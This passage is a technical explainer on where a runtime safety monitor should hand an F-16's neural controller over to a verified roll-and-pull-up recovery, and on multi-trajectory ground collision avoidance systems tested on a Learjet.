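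The edge of R is the boundary that Heidlauf and colleagues asked researchers to compute for the F-16. By the constant-speed estimate, allowing half a second for the roll, recovery from the default dive would have to start above about 1,700 feet. Under the 1.5-second rule, it could not start above about 2,470 feet.

The crash searches suggest that this estimate is too optimistic. If the competition's dives start at 2,330 feet, as in the Ψ-TaLiRo example, some of the steepest ones end in a crash. A monitor that relied on the simple formula would then switch at least 600 feet too late for those dives. It would also have to allow for the time between its checks, because even at ten checks per second the aircraft descends about 50 feet between them.

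Proving where the boundary lies would mean verifying the backup manoeuvre on the full model, which no one seems to have done. This should still be easier than verifying a neural controller, because engineers can choose a backup that is simple to analyse and need to verify it only once, however often they retrain the network.

A single escape maneuver may also not be enough. The roll and pull-up suits a fighter, which can climb over most obstacles, but a transport aircraft may have to turn away from a mountain. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests* (Trombetta, 2016) describes a system that predicts three or five escape paths at once. It waits until every path would come within a safety margin of the terrain, then flies the one that would take longest to hit the ground. In flight tests with a Learjet and simulated terrain, three paths were enough if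 all three included a climb.

With several escape paths, R contains every state from which at least one of them works, so the monitor can intervene later. Each path needs its own proof, though, and a path that avoids the ground may lead towards another aircraft. AFRL and its partners have therefore developed a combined system for F-16s and similar jets that guards against collisions with the ground and with other aircraft.
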